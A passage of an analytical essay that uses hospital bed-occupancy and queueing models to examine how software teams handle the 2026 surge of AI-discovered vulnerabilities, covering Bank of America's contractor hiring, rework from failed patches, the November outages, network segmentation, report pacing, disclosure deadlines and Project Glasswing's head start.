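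The 92.5% figure is less certain than the mechanism. *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* treated each of 102 Swiss hospitals as having its own danger level. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* found that intensive-care deaths during COVID-19 rose with occupancy. If the link proves causal, it recommended keeping occupancy low rather than waiting for it to reach a threshold. So 92.5% isn't a suitable target for a software team, whose own limit nobody has measured.

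A tipping point affects which kind of extra capacity is worth buying. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that flexible staff called in only when a department neared the threshold would prevent as many deaths as permanent staff, at 43% lower cost. Sharing capacity between nearby hospitals would have avoided 34% of the deaths due to crowding. If one department is 98% full and a similar one is 82% full, moving patients until both are at 90% leaves both below the threshold. If harm instead rose steadily with occupancy, the move would only shift harm from one department to the other.

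Software projects can share triage more easily than repair, because checking a report takes less knowledge of a project than changing its code. Anthropic, for example, has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process and triage bug reports.

### Where the comparison fails

A developer who repairs one flaw can protect millions of machines, because everyone can copy the patch. A small increase in a project's repair capacity can therefore be worth a great deal to the public, even though the project may earn nothing from it. Copying helps much less with installation, because each organisation has to test the patch and restart its own systems.

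Attackers never use the great majority of flaws, so most flaws can wait for years, unlike most patients. Software teams can therefore leave far more work undone than a hospital could, provided they choose well which flaws to repair. But a neglected backlog of flaws lasts much longer than a crowded ward, because an untreated patient eventually leaves the queue, while a flaw stays until somebody repairs it or retires the software.

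A company that searches other people's code with AI can also decide how many reports to send each week. Many of its findings are therefore more like a hospital's planned operations than like emergencies, which a hospital can't turn away.

### Bank of America's contractors

Bank of America is the clearest case of emergency staffing in 2026. *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the bank brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help repair flaws that Mythos Preview and other models had found. They joined about 3,000 technical staff already doing this work.

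Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said he was worried that the bank could not get through Mythos's findings quickly enough, according to *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS. The 1,000 contractors hired to fix the flaws were still there in October, but the bank does not expect to need them in the long term, so it evidently expects the surge to pass.

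If the contractors are as productive as the permanent staff, they raise capacity by a third. If the staff could repair 100 flaws a week and 90 arrived, the contractors would raise spare capacity from 10 repairs a week to 43, and a backlog would clear more than four times as fast. But Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says AI lets companies find ten times as many flaws, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If every finding needed its own repair, no bank could hire enough people to handle a tenfold rise.

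The bank has not said how many flaws the contractors fixed, so how much they achieved is unknown. Their cost is also unclear. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports spending of hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but that figure includes work on money-laundering controls after a large fine. CBINEWS puts the combined figure at more than $200 million and notes that Moynihan did not break it down.

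Few defenders could do what the bank did. Curl's maintainers can't get people who understand curl from a staffing agency, and the PHP team had trouble finding anyone who knew the part of PHP that contained its 2026 flaws.

### The cost of training newcomers

New people reduce a team's capacity at first, because experienced members have to stop work to teach them. Fred Brooks, who managed software development at IBM, observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

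Whether this holds in a surge depends on how long the newcomers stay. Suppose ten people each repair 10 flaws a week, and four newcomers join at the start of the ten-week surge in the earlier example. For the first eight weeks, the newcomers repair nothing and each takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time, so capacity falls from 100 flaws a week to 90. After that, they no longer need help and each repairs five flaws a week, which raises capacity to 120.

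| | Peak backlog | Weeks to clear after the surge | Total exposure, flaw-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 1,000 | 100 | 55,000 |
| Newcomers leave when the surge ends | 1,040 | 104 | 59,500 |
| Newcomers stay until the backlog clears | 1,040 | 35 | 23,500 |
| The extra people were trained beforehand | 800 | 27 | 14,700 |

As Brooks predicted, the newcomers make the peak slightly worse. If they leave as soon as the rate of incoming flaws returns to normal, the team would have done better without them. If they stay, exposure falls by 57%, because most of it builds up after the surge. Emergency staff therefore need contracts that run until the backlog clears, which may be long after managers and the press have stopped paying attention.

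Training people in advance is better still, but it means paying for spare capacity in quiet years. A company can reduce that cost by training its ordinary developers in the security work and having them do it only during a surge, much as hospitals move nurses between wards. Volunteer projects would need someone else to pay for this.

### Patches that have to be redone

A team can also raise its output by testing less, as long as the patches work. A failed patch returns to the queue as new work, and the second attempt can fail too. If a share r of patches fail, each lasting repair takes 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, so:

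utilisation with rework = ρ/(1 − r)

A failure rate of one in ten raises utilisation from 90% to 100%. The table assumes 90 new flaws and capacity for 100 attempts a week, with an M/M/1 queue.

| Patches that fail | Attempts needed per week | Average weeks until a lasting repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 92 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 95 | 0.20 |
| 8% | 98 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 100 | no limit |

Redoing a failed patch may take less work than dealing with the damage it caused. When a patch stops a payment system, people have to find the cause, restore the service and answer angry customers. If this cleanup takes as much work as three more patches, the queue saturates when only 2.7% of patches fail.

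Suppose that skipping some tests lets the same team produce patches 10% faster. If failed patches only have to be redone, the team still produces more working patches unless the failure rate rises from 2% to about 11%. If cleaning up after each failure also takes as much work as three patches, the gain disappears at just over 4%. A vendor that leaves the cleanup to its customers would count only the redone patches, and would test too little.

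### The November outages

US officials linked the outages of November 2026 to hurried patching, though the cause is in dispute. Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems, according to three anonymous sources. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats this account from The Washington Sun without having verified it.

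The publicly stated causes fit that account less well. The table draws on Lichtenberg (2026), *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, and ABC News.

| Outage | Public explanation | Evidence of a hurried security patch |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, nearly 24 hours | A bug in a July update to network gateway servers | An update was at fault, but it was months old |
| Federal Aviation Administration, more than four hours | Replacing copper wire with fibre flooded an older network with data | None |
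| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" | Too vague to tell |
| Apple | A faulty internal update | Possible, but the purpose is not given |
| NSA classified network | Routine maintenance | Possible, but the purpose is not given |

Nearly all of these systems failed during a change or because of an earlier one. But routine changes cause outages every year. The most damaging outage here came from rewiring and led to more than 9,100 cancelled flights on a single Friday. The cases don't show how often security patches failed, or that they were failing more often.

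The mechanism is still credible. The Straits Times reports that Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. He said these patches change components that everything else depends on. His company sells security services, but engineers have long known that rushing changes like these is risky.

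Microsoft's case also shows how late a failure can appear. A team that cut testing in July might see its output rise all summer, conclude that the shortcut was safe, and then have to redo work in November. A low failure rate among this autumn's patches would therefore be weak evidence that they are sound.

### Protection that needs no patch

Some systems will not get a patch in time, no matter how many people work on it. In November, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warned that "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure", according to a press report cited by Hendrix and Faler.

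Defenders can sometimes block a flaw by switching off the feature that contains it, but they have to know about the flaw, and the advice on what to switch off may be wrong, as much of it was for PHP2Shell. General protections also work against flaws that nobody has found. In May Anthropic recommended safer default settings, logins that require more than a password, and detailed logs that help staff notice intruders, because none of these depends on a particular patch arriving in time. These measures also take staff time, but one change can reduce the danger from hundreds of flaws.

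Dividing a network into sections is the only such protection compared with faster repair in the queueing models. Faghani modeled both options on 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, running each 32 times with flaw discovery sped up eightfold.

| | Doubled repair capacity | Divided network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog per system | 0.330 | 0.883 | 0.343 |
| Risk index | 0.657 | 0.828 | 0.623 |
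| Extent of spread (0.838 with neither) | 0.587 | 0.790 | 0.548 |
| Steps until a fifth of the network is compromised | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Dividing the network does worse than faster repair on every measure here, even the spread of an attack, for which Faghani's abstract favours division. The differences in risk are much larger than the simulation's margins of error, which are about 0.01.

The model's equations suggest why. Dividing the network weakened the connections between systems by 60%. The chance that an intruder spreads along a connection also depends on the factor 1 − e^(−0.55B), where B is the backlog of the system at the other end. Doubling repair capacity cut the average backlog from 0.883 to 0.330, assuming that dividing the network didn't change the backlog. This lowers the factor by 57%, from about 0.38 to 0.17. Faster repair thus slowed the spread almost as much as dividing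 the network did, and it also prevented attackers from breaking into systems directly.

This advantage would shrink in a worse overload. If doubling repair capacity cut the backlog from ten flaws per system to five, the factor would fall only from 0.996 to 0.936. Nearly every system would still be easy to enter from its neighbours, and weakening the connections would slow an intruder far more. The claim in Faghani's abstract may therefore hold for organisations that are far behind on repairs.

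The simulation probably also undervalues dividing the network, because a compromised system never recovers in the equation that updates each system, so slowing an intruder only postpones the damage. In a real company, staff use that time to find the intruder and disconnect the affected machines. A separate part of the paper includes recovery, and there an attack dies out if defenders contain compromised systems faster than the intruder can spread. Dividing the network slows that spread, so it can stop an attack altogether.

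Faghani calls the simulation synthetic and warns against treating its results as measured probabilities. The simulation also doesn't compare costs. Most organisations can't double their repair capacity. Dividing a network is a large project, but a company can finish it and the division mostly lasts.

### Slowing the reports

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. This can seem only to hide the queue, because the flaws remain in the software while Anthropic holds the reports.

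But holding reports back doesn't delay repairs if the maintainers are already fully occupied. In the ten-week surge, a team that can repair 100 flaws a week will do so whether 1,000 reports are waiting in its inbox or the finder's. The total exposure is 55,000 flaw-weeks either way. Holding reports back does change how the waiting affects the people involved and who learns of the flaws.

A steady flow of reports keeps maintainers from becoming so overloaded that they make mistakes, and fewer people know about each flaw, so a leak is less likely. A team can also run closer to its limit when its work is predictable. Swedish guidelines set a target of 85% bed occupancy for emergency care but 95% for planned care, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*. By Kingman's approximation, spacing the same number of reports evenly would halve the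 average wait in a queue with memoryless arrivals and repair times. If repair times varied so much that their standard deviation was three times their mean, the wait would fall by only 10%.

Delaying reports does harm when it leaves maintainers idle. If a finder sends 80 reports a week to a team that can handle 100, capacity for 20 repairs goes unused each week, so the team should keep a small stock of reports and set the pace itself. Delay also does harm when the finder holds back a serious flaw while maintainers work on trivial ones. This may have happened in May, when Anthropic had sent more than 1,000 milder reports while hundreds of confirmed serious findings waited, although the two groups may have concerned different projects.

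No pacing agreement should cover a flaw that attackers are already using. The case for waiting weakens as other people's models improve, because someone else is then more likely to find the same secret flaw. The original finder can't see that happening, and may believe a backlog is safe long after others have found the flaws in it.

Some projects reduce the inflow by no longer paying for reports. Curl closed its bug bounty, which had rewarded outsiders for finding flaws, at the end of January 2026. This discourages people who send poor reports in the hope of money, but it also removes a reason to look for serious flaws or to report them rather than sell them. Searchers may also move to other companies' software, as Mosk found they did when they had to compete with Mythos Preview. Paying only for severe, well-demonstrated flaws keeps more of a bounty's benefit, though somebody still has to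 check which reports qualify.

### Deadlines in a surge

A disclosure deadline runs from the day the finder reports the flaw, so pacing reports matters more as deadlines get shorter. Suppose the finder reports each flaw immediately, the team repairs 100 flaws a week in order of arrival, and nobody grants extensions. The team receives reports of 11,000 flaws over the ten-week surge and the 100-week recovery.

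| Deadline | Flaws made public before their patch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0 | 0% |
| 60 days | 1,570 | 14% |
| 45 days | 3,930 | 36% |
| 30 days | 6,290 | 57% |

The longest wait for a patch is ten weeks, so a 90-day deadline exposes no flaws before they are patched. A 30-day deadline exposes more than half of all the flaws, and over 80% of those arrive after the surge has ended. If the finder instead held each report until the team was ready for it, the flaw would be patched on the same date but long before its deadline. It would also stay secret until then, which is usually much safer than being public while unpatched.

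Shorter deadlines make sense if they push vendors to add capacity. If the 30-day deadline led this team to raise its capacity to 120 a week from the start, about 1,570 flaws would miss the deadline, a quarter as many as at its current capacity. A large company that has been slow by choice could probably do this, but a volunteer project can't. For a volunteer project, a strict deadline mostly determines how many of its flaws attackers can read about. So the extensions and agreed pace in Anthropic's policy matter more to small projects than the number of days in the deadline.

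### Project Glasswing's head start

Early access to a model is meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable one, though it does not change the number of flaws.

Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview from 7 April. By late May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

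How long this advantage lasted depends on which attackers are meant. On 22 May Anthropic still had no public model of this class. By mid-June it had released Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse, and the US government had barred exports of both models. Kobie says the government lifted that restriction after three weeks. The partners therefore had exclusive access for six to ten weeks. Safeguards may have kept the most dangerous abilities from attackers for longer. But OpenAI independently found one of the PHP flaws by 11 August, and reports emerged in September that attackers had used hundreds of AI agents against PaperCut servers. The useful head start was probably between two and five months.

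That is enough time to write many patches, but not to install them everywhere. Suppose a partner found a flaw on the first day and released the patch two weeks later, and its customers then patched at the speed the Cyentia Institute measured before the surge. They would have closed about a third of the vulnerability instances after two months and a little over half after five months. Most of the flaws were not found on the first day, so the true shares would be lower.

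Companies such as Cloudflare, which run the software they write, could use nearly all of the head start, but a hospital whose equipment contains a partner's code could use very little. Open-source projects ran out of time before they finished the work. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A longer head start would have helped them only if they had also had more people to check the reports and write the patches.
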